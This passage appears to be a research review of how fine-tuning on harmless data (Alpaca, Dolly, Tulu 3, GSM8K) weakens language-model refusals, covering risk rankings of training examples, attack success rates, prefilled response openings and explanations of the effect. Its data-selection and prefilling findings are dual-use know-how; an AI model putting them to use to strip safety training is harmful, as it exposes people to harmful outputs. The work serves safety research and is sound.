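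Short answers may account for some of the overlap. Several of the sums that He and colleagues found in Alpaca have a single number as the answer, so they could be damaging because they are short and not because they are maths. That can't explain GSM8K, whose solutions are usually several sentences long. Some gradient rankings also give short answers high scores for technical reasons, and both teams had to correct for this.

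In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ranked Dolly examples by risk separately for Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, using changes in each model's internal state that go with complying instead of refusing. For all three models, the 1,000 riskiest examples had much longer answers than the 1,000 safest. The riskiest were more often brainstorming and open-ended questions, while the safest were mostly classification, extracting information from a passage, and questions about a supplied text.

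Training confirmed that the examples ranked as riskier did more damage. On one set of harmful requests, the attack success rate for Llama-3 was 91.0% after training on the 1,000 riskiest examples, 37.0% after training on 1,000 random ones, and 2.0% after training on the 1,000 safest.

This fits the finding about lists fairly well, since people often answer a brainstorming request with a list. It is harder to reconcile with short answers being dangerous. In one of the safest examples, the question is whether cats have wings and the answer is two short sentences, and several of Guan and colleagues' unusual examples belong to the categories that Zhang and colleagues found safest. The two studies used different models and different numbers of examples, and Zhang and colleagues did not vary length on its own. Some of their riskiest examples are also not quite harmless, such as instructions for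 a child on how to fake a fever to get out of school. A few examples like that could account for some of the damage because of their content rather than their length or format.

A retest gives another reason to be cautious about these rankings. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied He and colleagues' two rankings and Guan and colleagues' adjusted ranking to Alpaca and Dolly, using Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-7B. For each ranking, they trained models on five sets of 1,000 examples, spaced from the top of the ranking to the bottom. The top set should do the most damage if a ranking works, but it did so in only 6 of the 18 combinations of ranking, model and dataset.

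In some of the failures, the top-ranked examples did far less damage than lower-ranked ones. When Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on Dolly examples chosen by He and colleagues' gradient ranking, the attack success rate was 3.5% for the top set and 38.7% for the middle set. For the same model fine-tuned on Alpaca examples chosen by Guan and colleagues' ranking, it was 2.9% for the top set and 25.8% for the bottom set.

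Wang and colleagues were promoting their own ranking. Their test used ten times as many examples, twice as many training passes, different harmful requests and a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, so it was not a replication. A ranking that finds the worst 100 examples could still do poorly at sorting thousands. Even so, the retest makes it risky to assume that the features of a top 100 from Llama-2 describe dangerous data in general. The rewriting test avoids this problem because its result doesn't depend on any ranking.

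### Patterns in the Tulu 3 data

Alpaca and Dolly are small, old datasets. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied Tulu 3, a public training set of 939,343 examples from many sources. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of known unsafe answers, and found that models trained on the rest were harder to attack. They then looked within each source for words that were more common in the removed examples than in the rest.

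Three kinds of example stood out:

- **Failed tool runs.** In NuminaMath, a source of maths problems that the model solves by writing and running code, the filter removed examples containing a Python error 1.71 times as often as the source's average. In one, the code fails because a software library is missing.
- **Narrative arithmetic.** In another maths source, the filter more often removed problems that carry quantities through a story, such as sharing a budget between five community centres. It removed problems with algebra at 0.70 times the average rate.
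- **Simple coding tasks.** In PersonaHub, the filter removed requests to "write a Python function" 1.74 times as often as average, and calculus problems about half as often.

The arithmetic pattern fits what He and colleagues found with GSM8K. The kind of maths also seems to matter, since the filter removed 19.4% of a Tulu 3 source based on GSM8K but only 7.9% of NuminaMath, which has more symbolic work. Lists are not among the patterns that Reddy and colleagues report.

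The other two patterns are weaker than they sound because the removal rates are relative to each source's average. If the filter removed 7.9% of NuminaMath overall, it removed about 14% of the examples with a Python error. It removed about 16% of the simple coding tasks in PersonaHub. Both figures are below the 20% it removed from Tulu 3 as a whole, so these examples look risky only compared with others from the same source. The coding pattern also does not hold in CodeAlpaca, which is mostly programming requests. There, the filter removed answers with working code slightly less often than average and general discussions of software design at 1.75 times the average rate.

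Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may be riskier than elaborate ones, perhaps because they teach the model to comply immediately. Length alone does not explain which examples the filter removed, since they were clearly shorter in only 6 of the 11 main sources. In two collections of conversations, the filter removed English examples more often than non-English ones, although earlier research had found that fine-tuning on other languages can damage safety.

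An example's removal does not prove that it was harmful. The filter removed about 40% of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two sources meant to teach models to handle harmful requests safely. One of the removed examples is a plain refusal to help someone share illegal pornography, which seems unlikely to weaken refusals. The filter compared examples only with unsafe answers, and He and colleagues had found that gradient rankings could go badly wrong without safe answers for comparison.

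Reddy and colleagues call the patterns "suggestive rather than established" and do not claim that the patterns cause the loss of safety. They propose testing this directly by removing only the NuminaMath examples with Python errors, training a model on the rest, and checking whether attacks succeed less often.

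## How large is the effect on newer models?

Most of the figures so far come from Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023. In *Safety Offset Learning* (October 2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues tested three newer models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Ordinary harmless data barely changed how these models answered harmful requests, and the Alpaca examples that had greatly weakened Llama-2's refusals had only a slightly larger effect. Other recent studies found that ordinary data weakened refusals much more, sometimes in the same models.

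### A retest of the selected Alpaca examples

The researchers trained separate copies of each model on 1,000 ordinary examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, on the 100 Alpaca examples chosen by He and colleagues' method, and on openly harmful data. Each run lasted 300 weight updates. They then gave the models harmful requests from three public test sets (AdvBench, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench), and Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated the responses for harm from 1 to 5 using Qi and colleagues' scoring guide. The table gives the average scores.

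| Model | Training data | AdvBench | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 1.04 | 1.68 | 1.50 |
| | Selected | 1.20 | 1.57 | 1.60 |
| | Openly harmful | 4.74 | 3.54 | 3.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 1.13 | 1.69 | 1.36 |
| | Selected | 1.59 | 2.24 | 1.88 |
| | Openly harmful | 4.64 | 3.46 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| | Selected | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.19 |
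| | Openly harmful | 4.59 | 3.24 | 3.63 |

Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.01 on AdvBench before fine-tuning, so ordinary data barely changed its score. The comparison omits the original models' scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so it is hard to tell whether 1.69 on HarmBench is an increase or the model's starting score.

Wang, Hu and colleagues ran these tests as a comparison for their own harmless-looking dataset, so they had little reason to look for settings in which the older examples would do more damage. Their dataset gave AdvBench scores between 2.08 and 2.82. The newer models can therefore still lose refusals to data with harmless content, even if He and colleagues' examples no longer have much effect on them.

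### Why did the selected examples do less damage?

The difference in measures doesn't explain the gap by itself. The study by He and colleagues reported the share of responses rated 5, which was 71% for Llama-2 after training on the most damaging Alpaca examples. Even if every other response got a 1, the average harm score would be 0.71 × 5 + 0.29 × 1 = 3.84. An average of 1.59 means that at most 15% of responses were rated 5. The two teams also used different judge models, but the judges would have to disagree wildly to produce a gap this large. Guan and colleagues had also found heavy damage to Llama-2 from examples chosen this way, using the same 1-to-5 scale.

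The examples may also have been a poor match for the newer models. Wang, Hu and colleagues do not mention re-ranking Alpaca for each new model, so they probably used examples that He and colleagues had picked with Llama-2. But in 2024, examples picked that way still seriously weakened the refusals of Llama-3-8B, the model just before Llama-3.1-8B. The mismatch could therefore explain some of the drop, but probably not most of it.

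*DataShield*, the June 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, used He and colleagues' gradient ranking to choose 1,000 examples for training Llama-3.1-8B. When the examples came from Alpaca, the attack success rate on HarmBench was 16.5%, barely above the 14.0% for random examples. When they came from Dolly, it was 73.5%, compared with 13.0% for random examples. The Alpaca result agrees with the October retest, but that retest did not include Dolly, and the Dolly result is a good reason not to generalise from it.

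The October study did not test Llama-2 under the same conditions, so it cannot show whether the effect was smaller because the newer models are more resistant or because the fine-tuning was milder. Better safety training is the most hopeful explanation, and developers may well have improved it since Llama-2, but the newer models also differ in size, architecture and original training data.

### Ordinary data in other studies

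Zhang and colleagues also trained three models on 1,000 randomly chosen examples, repeating the random choice three times and averaging the results. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge the responses. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench and on DirectHarm4, a set of plainly worded harmful requests.

| Model | Test set | Before training | Random Alpaca | Random Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
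| Llama-3-8B | DirectHarm4 | 12.8% | 36.8% | 37.0% |
| | HarmBench | 3.5% | 18.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DirectHarm4 | 11.0% | 26.3% | 21.5% |
| | HarmBench | 9.5% | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DirectHarm4 | 9.5% | 26.3% | 26.8% |
| | HarmBench | 6.5% | 9.0% | 10.5% |

Safety fell in every row, though by only a few points in some of them. (The researchers also used Qi and colleagues' 330 instructions, but the published figures for random Alpaca and random Dolly are identical for all three models. That looks like a copying error, so the table leaves them out.)

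Larger fine-tuning datasets weakened Llama-3.1-8B's refusals more. After training on 10,000 random examples, it gave harmful answers to 47.5% of HarmBench requests with Alpaca and 80.0% with Dolly. Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 21.5% after training on 10,000 Alpaca examples, even though it had done worse than Llama-3.1-8B after training on 1,000. The newer model was not consistently safer to fine-tune.

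These results are hard to reconcile with the October study, where ordinary Alpaca data had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B. One difference is the amount of data. Zhang and colleagues made three passes through up to 10,000 examples, while the October study's 300 updates in batches of four amount to little more than one pass through 1,000. Longer training on the same small file does not seem to be enough to weaken refusals. When Wang, Hu and colleagues continued one run on ordinary data to 1,000 updates with Llama-3.2-3B, the AdvBench harm score was still 1.04.

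Safety can also fall unevenly during fine-tuning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tracked Qwen3-8B as it trained on 5,000 ordinary Dolly examples, using a separate model to score its responses for safety, with higher scores meaning safer responses. The score fell from about 5.0 to 4.0 early in training, then dropped below 1.0. Measuring only the early phase would have made the effect look mild.

The measured effect also depends on which harmful requests are used in testing. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used plain fine-tuning as a baseline for its own method. Plain fine-tuning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's safety score from 94.4% to 88.5% on AdvBench, but from 78.9% to 34.8% on SORRY-Bench. Gemma-2-2B lost 3.5 points on AdvBench and 14.5 on SORRY-Bench, while Qwen2-7B lost more on AdvBench than on SORRY-Bench. AdvBench dates from 2023, and developers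 may have trained newer models to refuse requests much like those in it, so a small drop on AdvBench is weak evidence that a model still refuses other harmful requests.

SORRY-Bench covers 44 topics, including medical, financial and legal advice that a model may not be qualified to give. Its usual scoring measures only whether the model fulfilled the request. An answer to a legal question could count as fulfilment but rate low on a scale of harm, which may partly explain why Wang, Hu and colleagues found so little change on the same requests.

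The evidence on maths data also conflicts. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K made Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B substantially less safe, though training on harmful data had a larger effect. But in the October study, training on 1,000 GSM8K problems gave a harm score of just 1.06 on AdvBench.

### Do training settings explain the loss?

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training settings cause much of the damage blamed on harmless data. They varied the learning rate, batch size, number of passes through the data and gradient accumulation (combining the gradients from several batches before updating the weights). Small batches and high learning rates tended to make a model less safe without making it more useful.

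With standard settings, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 16.0% on AdvBench after training on Dolly and 18.5% after training on Alpaca. With the best settings found, the rates were 4.6% and 8.1%. These rates were measured by searching the responses for refusal phrases. For the model trained on Dolly, the average harm score given by a judge model fell less sharply, from 1.59 to 1.34.

With the gentler run on Dolly, the MT-Bench score for helpfulness rose from 4.46 to 4.89, so the improvement in safety does not seem to be simply a result of the model learning less. On Alpaca, the helpfulness score fell from 4.98 to 4.67. The tuned Llama-2 model also did worse on harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones, with its score falling from 80.5% to 74.8%, so some of the improvement in safety may have come from refusing more often in general.

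Kim and colleagues repeated the Dolly comparison on two other models and on WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests in disguise.

| Model | AdvBench, standard → best settings | WildJailbreak, standard → best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 16.0% → 4.6% | 57.5% → 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5% → 13.3% | 83.1% → 66.7% |
| Phi-3-3B | 49.0% → 18.3% | 80.0% → 65.7% |

Better settings helped in every case, but the remaining rates are still substantial. The WildJailbreak figures are hard to interpret without the rates before fine-tuning, because the original models may already have answered many disguised requests.

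Another of the team's results suggests that the data matters as well. When they trained Llama-2 on Orca, a dataset whose answers include detailed explanations, the attack success rate was 0.0% with 15,000 examples and 0.2% with 50,000. Orca also gave better helpfulness scores than Dolly or Alpaca. If the settings alone explained the effect, changing the dataset should not have made such a difference.

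Fraser and colleagues tested this more directly with a small Llama-3.2 model. They kept the questions in Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones the model wrote itself. With the same training procedure, the model ended up much less harmful than it did with the original answers. After one pass through the self-written Dolly answers, it was slightly safer than before training, though its safety eventually fell slightly below the starting point.

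Training settings could still explain part of the gap between the 2024 and 2026 results. He and colleagues changed all the model's weights, while Wang, Hu and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small add-on. When Kim and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama-2 on Dolly, the AdvBench rate was 3.7% instead of 16.0%. Batch size may also have contributed, since the October study used batches of four, and Guan and colleagues found that their selected examples did the most damage to Llama-2 in batches of 10 to 20. But LoRA does not reliably protect a model. Zhang and colleagues used it for all their runs, including the one that ended with an attack success rate of 80.0%. They attached the add-on to more parts of the model, which may have given training more room to change its behaviour.

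### Uneven effects across languages

Whether harmless fine-tuning data weakens or strengthens refusals can depend on the language it is written in. For *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 harmless examples with Gemini's help, patterned on Dolly, and checked by hand that none touched on safety. They translated the examples into eight other languages and used each version to fine-tune six small models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.2 and Qwen3 families. The table shows the share of English SORRY-Bench requests that the smallest model in each family fulfilled, averaged over three runs.

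| Model | Before training | Trained in English | Trained in Portuguese | Trained in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

After fine-tuning, Gemma complied with far more harmful requests, Llama with somewhat more, and Qwen with fewer. Qwen also followed fewer harmless requests, so training may have made it worse at following instructions in general rather than safer.

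The team deliberately chose strong training settings. When they reduced the weight given to the LoRA add-on to a quarter, Gemma's rate after English training fell from 65.5% to 44.1%. This supports Kim and colleagues' view that settings matter, but the rate was still well above the original 30.2%.

Testing only in English can also miss the damage. Gemma-3-4B hardly changed in English after training on the English examples, and training in most of the other languages made it more likely to refuse English requests. But after training in Portuguese, it fulfilled four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as it had before. A provider that tested this model only in English could conclude that fine-tuning had made it safer.

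Models with 3 and 4 billion weights generally changed less than the smallest ones. Hawkins and colleagues also ran a limited test on larger models, in English and Hindi, using the milder settings. After fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B fulfilled more harmful requests in English, while Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion weights fulfilled fewer. These results give no simple rule for predicting how a much larger model would change.

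### Missing measurements on large hosted models

None of these studies measures the effect of ordinary harmless data on one of the largest hosted models. The closest test was in 2025, when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly through OpenAI's service. The fine-tuned versions fulfilled fewer SORRY-Bench requests than the original, whereas the team's open models fulfilled more after fine-tuning. Five GPT-4o-mini versions trained on Alpaca with different random seeds were also safer than the original on average, though their scores varied widely.

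The team suspected that OpenAI had added safety measures during training or use, so the result may reflect those measures more than the model's own resistance. Despite the increase in refusals, one version trained on Dolly produced a death threat, and the researchers had seen nothing like that from the original model.

Such tests are awkward for outside researchers to run. Partway through testing, OpenAI flagged the researchers' account for generating political campaign material, almost certainly because of the ten SORRY-Bench questions on that subject. The researchers dropped those questions and used the other 430.

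Guo and colleagues tested three more hosted models in 2026, but all were small, cheap versions: GPT-4.1 nano and two generations of Gemini Flash-Lite. They also altered the harmless examples to make them more damaging, so their results do not show how an ordinary customer's file would affect refusals.

For a useful measurement, researchers could fine-tune a large hosted model on ordinary, selected and openly harmful data, repeat each run with several seeds, and test the model in more than one language before and after. Outsiders now have fewer chances to do this because OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new customers. Microsoft and OpenAI test fine-tuned models before deployment, so they probably have relevant figures, but their public guides do not include any.

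## Why do harmless answers weaken refusals of harmful requests?

Recipe data contains no harmful requests, so something a model learns when fine-tuned on recipes must change how it responds to harmful requests. Researchers have proposed three main explanations, and each predicts different results.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Refusal depends on a response's opening words, and harmless answers change how responses open | Most damage comes early in training, and answers that open the way the model already does are safer |
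| Some harmless examples push the weights in nearly the same direction as harmful ones | The examples whose gradients most resemble those of harmful answers do the most damage |
| Answering requests that the model tends to refuse teaches it to answer instead of refusing in general | With the same answers, requests that the model refuses more often at first do more damage |

### Opening words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the 330 harmful instructions from the 2023 experiments. They argue that safety training mainly changes these first few tokens. A model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so a refusal naturally follows "I cannot", and little after that needs to change in training.

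The researchers tested this on the base version of Llama-2, which has had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but this fell to 2.1% when the researchers started each response with "I apologize, but I cannot". The aligned model almost never gave a harmful answer on its own, but it did so 42.1% of the time when they started its response with the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

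Harmless data could disrupt these openings because its answers often begin differently from an aligned model's. Llama-2-7B-Chat gives very high probability to stock phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in many datasets start directly with the content. Suppose an answer about boiling an egg starts with "About", but the model strongly favors "Sure" and gives "About" a probability of only 0.1%. The loss on that token is then 6.9, compared with 1.6 at a probability of 20%, so the first updates will change the openings a lot. Qi, Panda and colleagues suggest that these large changes also affect answers to harmful requests, making "I cannot" less likely there.

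Most of the damage occurred early in training, which fits the explanation that the openings of the answers are responsible. When Llama-2 was trained on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten updates and was 25.5% after more than 600. On a dataset of database queries, the rate was 13.6% after ten updates and 14.9% at the end. However, large early updates might do damage in some other way, so the timing alone does not show that the openings are responsible.

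For a more direct test, the team penalised changes to the first five tokens of each answer while leaving the model fairly free to change the rest. They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates. The table shows the attack success rates for Llama-2 with each measure alone and with both together.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Slow start only | Protected openings only | Both |
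|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Openly harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |

Protecting the openings made a large difference with harmful data, while a slow start alone made none. With harmless data, a slow start was enough to prevent most of the damage, and without one, protecting the openings did almost nothing for SAMSum. The harmless results therefore support Kim and colleagues' point about gentle training settings more than they support the idea that openings are special.

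The same team also trained Llama-2 to return to a refusal after the first part of a harmful answer, so that its safety depended less on the opening. After ordinary training on SAMSum, the attack success rate was then 2.1%, compared with 23.4% without the refusal training. After training on the database queries, it was 3.8%, compared with 15.4%. This is better evidence for the explanation, although the extra safety examples might have helped whatever their form.

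Several earlier results also fit this explanation. Fraser and colleagues had the model write its own answers, which did much less damage than the originals and presumably opened in the model's usual way. Rewriting answers as lists, which was so damaging in the experiments by He and colleagues, also changes how the answers open. The same group found that gradients from the first ten tokens of an answer were more informative than gradients from the whole answer.

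Safety training can reach beyond the opening of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training had suppressed each token of unsafe responses. With a standard method, suppression was weak beyond the opening. Training in stages made suppression 2.7 times as strong, on average, between the 20th and 100th tokens. If openings are the weak point, models trained in stages should refuse more reliably after fine-tuning on harmless data.

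*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that fine-tuning five more recent models on openly harmful data cut the probability that a response opens with a refusal from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07. This doesn't show that harmless data weakens refusals in the same way.

### Similar weight changes

The second explanation is the basis for He and colleagues' gradient ranking. As expected, fine-tuning on the 100 highest-ranked Alpaca examples weakened Llama-2's refusals far more than fine-tuning on random ones.

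But resemblance to harmful answers was not enough to identify the examples that most weaken refusals, on either Alpaca or Dolly. When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples only by this resemblance, fine-tuning on the top 100 gave an attack success rate of 46.6%, while the bottom 100 gave 53.1%. The ranking worked only when it also compared the examples with refusals of the same harmful requests. One possible reason is that harmful answers and refusals are similar as text, so their gradients may share features unrelated to safety. Subtracting one gradient from the other would remove those features.

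Guo, Chen and colleagues argue in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026) that gradient similarity to harmful examples is not the main reason refusals weaken. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful examples. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples. They concluded that the choice of examples affects how much damage training does, but that ordinary training can do plenty without especially dangerous examples.

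The conclusion may be right, but this test does not rule out the second explanation. Guo, Chen and colleagues ranked examples only by their resemblance to harmful answers, the version of the ranking that had failed in 2024, so their supposedly safe examples may not have been the safest available. They also tried the lowest-ranked examples from Guan and colleagues' method and got 66.7%, but that method identifies unusual examples and does not measure resemblance to harmful ones.

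Wang, Hu and colleagues compared how different datasets change a model's weights. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on two openly harmful datasets, on ordinary harmless data, and on their own harmless dataset that weakens refusals. They then measured how similar the changes were in one group of weights, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The harmless dataset that weakens refusals scored 0.30 and 0.14 against the two harmful datasets. Ordinary data scored almost the same, at 0.29 and 0.11. The two harmful datasets scored only 0.26 against each other.

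The overall direction therefore hardly distinguished damaging data from ordinary data. The researchers also looked separately at the 5% of weights where the two harmless runs differed most. In those weights, the damaging data scored 0.23 and 0.13 against the harmful datasets, while ordinary data scored 0.20 and 0.04. This fits the idea that harmful data and damaging harmless data share a small component, but the changes are far from "nearly the same direction". The comparison also covers only one run per dataset.

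Gradients at the start of training might be a poor guide for another reason. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) begin by asking why harmless training often damages safety when safety seems to depend on only a small number of the billions of directions in which the weights can move. If 1,000 out of 8 billion directions mattered, a random update would put only about one eight-millionth of its squared length into them, so harmless training should almost never damage safety.

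Their answer is that the gradient changes as the weights change. Even if the first step avoids the sensitive directions completely, the curvature of the loss can bend the path of training towards them. In their theory, this acts like a steady sideways acceleration, so the distance moved in the sensitive directions grows with the square of training time. The loss of safety grows with the square of that distance, which gives

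loss of safety ∝ λγ²t⁴

where t is training time, γ is how strongly the curvature bends the path, and λ is how sharply safety falls along the sensitive directions. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by at least about 16.

This result applies to early training and depends on particular assumptions, including that the first gradient has almost no component in the sensitive directions. Gradient rankings work on some datasets, which suggests that this assumption does not always hold. The formula also cannot describe a whole run in which damage levels off after ten updates, as it did on SAMSum. Still, the result shows how an example could look safe before training and weaken refusals later.

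A rival explanation is that harmless examples weaken refusals when they are too similar to one another. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) grouped Alpaca examples by the internal states they produced in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Training on 100 random examples from a group made up of lists gave a harmfulness rate of 56.3%, compared with 40.7% for 100 examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful ones. On Dolly, the rates were 68.7% for a uniform group and 52.3% for examples resembling harmful ones. The researchers suggest that a model fits uniform data too narrowly and loses its earlier safety training. But lists were already known to be damaging, so the Alpaca result can't show that uniformity was the cause.

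Hsiung, Pang and colleagues also varied the original safety training. They trained Llama-2 from its base version, using safety examples that were either very similar or very dissimilar to the later fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the models trained on similar safety examples were more harmful than the others by up to 10.3 percentage points. Whether a file is dangerous therefore depends partly on how the developer originally trained the model, which you can't learn by inspecting the file.

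### Learning to answer instead of refusing

Aligned models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. A cautious model might refuse a question from the poison-control line mentioned earlier. Wang, Hu and colleagues argue in *Safety Offset Learning* that training a model to answer such requests has something in common with harmful fine-tuning, because both teach the model to answer requests it was inclined to refuse. If the model learns to refuse less in general, it may also start answering harmful requests.

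To test this, they made four datasets from the same 100 Alpaca examples. The answers were identical in all four, but the requests differed in how often Llama-3.1-8B refused them before training. They then trained the model on each dataset for the same number of updates and measured its average harm score on AdvBench.

| Requests in the training data | Refused before training | Harm score after training |
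|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 6% | 1.07 |
| Second dataset | 18% | 1.62 |
| Third dataset | 49% | 1.72 |
| Fourth dataset | 88% | 2.03 |

The original Alpaca requests gave a score of 1.00, about the same as before any fine-tuning. The answers never changed, so the answers alone can't explain the differences. But the requests may have differed in ways other than how often the model refused them. Each result also comes from a single training run, so the gap between 1.62 and 1.72 could easily be chance, though the rise from 1.07 to 2.03 is harder to dismiss. Even the highest score is far below what openly harmful data gave for this model.

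A high initial refusal rate did not always lead to damage. In another experiment, the researchers made harmless requests sound alarming by adding the same words to each one. When the words always appeared in the same place, the model refused 94% of the requests before training, and the attack success rate after training was 5%. When their position varied, the model initially refused a similar share, 91%, but the attack success rate after training was 69%.

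Wang, Hu and colleagues explain the difference by whether the model can fit the training data with a surface rule. If the alarming words always appear in one place, the model can learn to ignore words in that place. It then continues to refuse harmful requests, because the rule does not apply to them. If no such rule works, the model has to become less inclined to refuse in general.

The initial refusals and the varying position of the words both seem to matter. With the words in a fixed place, the attack success rate never rose above 17%, even when the model had initially refused every training request. With the words in varying places, initial refusal rates of 33%, 43% and 91% led to attack success rates of 11%, 32% and 69%.

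These figures come from searching responses for refusal phrases, with one seed for each version of the data. The gap between 5% and 69% is much larger than the variation between seeds in other studies, but smaller differences may not be meaningful. No one can yet measure before training whether an arbitrary dataset allows a surface rule, so the second condition is easier to use for explaining a result than for predicting one.

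Wang, Hu and colleagues also tried to test whether the shift from refusing to answering was what weakened the model's refusals. They kept the requests that the model tended to refuse but replaced the answers with refusals. If the explanation is right, training on this data should leave safety intact. The trained model did refuse every harmful request, but it also refused all 200 ordinary requests in a separate test. With more varied refusals in the data, it still refused 66.5% of the ordinary requests, compared with 3.0% before training. Because the model refused so much, this result is little help in explaining why another model stopped refusing, and the researchers call the question unresolved.

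Unlearning mistaken refusals of harmless requests need not weaken justified refusals of harmful ones if the two work differently inside the model. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that refusals of harmful requests depend largely on one shared direction in a model's internal state. Steering a model away from that direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. When the model mistakenly refused harmless requests, its internal states looked more like those in which it answers. Yet the matched datasets suggest that unlearning mistaken refusals sometimes does weaken justified ones, perhaps because the model represents the requests in those datasets more like harmful ones.

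This explanation also barely applies to most ordinary fine-tuning files. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 2% of the Alpaca requests that He and colleagues selected, so it had very few refusals to unlearn when trained on them, though this training also did less damage to it than to older models.

### Does the model still recognise harm?

A model might stop refusing because it no longer recognises harmful requests, or because it recognises them and answers anyway. Guo, Chen and colleagues argue for the second explanation. In their view, safety training teaches a model to refuse when its existing knowledge tells it a request is harmful, and harmless fine-tuning disrupts this link without removing the knowledge.

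After extra safety training and then fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1-8B still had a refusal signal when given a harmful request, but a stronger signal to answer outweighed it. Researchers found this by reading the model's internal state at each layer as if it were the final one, to see which words it favoured for starting a response. Words that begin a refusal still gained strength through the middle and later layers, but words that begin a helpful answer rose earlier and ended up higher.

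Next, the researchers copied the internal state at the final layer from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. This restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. Copying in the other direction made the safe model prefer to comply. These results are weak evidence about where in the model the damage occurred, because the model computes its next word directly from the final layer's state, and replacing that state is almost the same as replacing the output.

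Refusals were easy to restore, which is better evidence that the model could still recognize harm. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate down to 0%. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. A model that could no longer recognize harm would probably have needed more. However, the team checked for side effects mainly with benchmarks of factual and reasoning questions, which might not reveal whether the model had also begun to refuse ordinary requests.

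Guo, Chen and colleagues also started the fine-tuned model's responses with "I'm sorry", which reduced the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without any training. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning had not erased the model's knowledge of harm. But in the 2024 experiments, a similar opening made the base version of Llama-2 much safer, even though it had never learned to refuse. The result may show only that helpful answers rarely begin with "I'm sorry".

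The study also helps explain why measurements of the damage vary so much. Training all the weights of the standard Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca examples raised its attack success rate to 75.4%, while training only a LoRA add-on left it at 2.4%. With 5,000 examples, the rate was 71.2% for full training and 44.8% for LoRA, so LoRA seems to delay the damage more than prevent it. After extra safety training on about 10,000 refusals, a model refused every test request, but full training on 100 Alpaca examples made it answer 59.6% of them.

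Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, reached a similar view by studying models that take spoken requests. Each of these models has an encoder, which turns sound into numbers, and a language model, which produces the response. Fine-tuning changed only the language model, so any loss of safety had to come from those changes.

The researchers fine-tuned three such models on harmless spoken questions. Before this, one of them, Kimi-Audio, gave harmful answers to 4.6% of spoken harmful requests. That rose to 87.1% after training on the quarter of the questions closest in meaning to harmful requests, but only to 5.4% after training on a random quarter. The kind of resemblance that weakened refusals more differed between models. For Qwen2.5-Omni, it was sounding like the harmful recordings rather than being close to them in meaning.

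The team then measured a refusal signal inside two of the models, based on the difference between their internal states when they refused and when they complied. In one Audio Flamingo 3 run, the signal near the final layer fell from about 186 to about 8, while the share of harmful answers rose from 7.7% to 32.1%. The signal fell similarly in Qwen2.5-Omni, but that model had complied with only one of the 520 harmful requests before training, so its signal was calculated using a single example of compliance.

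Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still detected harm but had stopped refusing. One reason they give is that the encoder had not changed. But recognising a harmful request presumably also involves the language model, which had changed, and they did not directly measure whether it still detected harm. Their other reason is that a system prompt telling the models to refuse harmful requests brought the rate on the main test to 0% for two models and 0.6% for the third. A model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones to follow that instruction selectively, but the test used only harmful requests, so it can't show that the models were refusing selectively.

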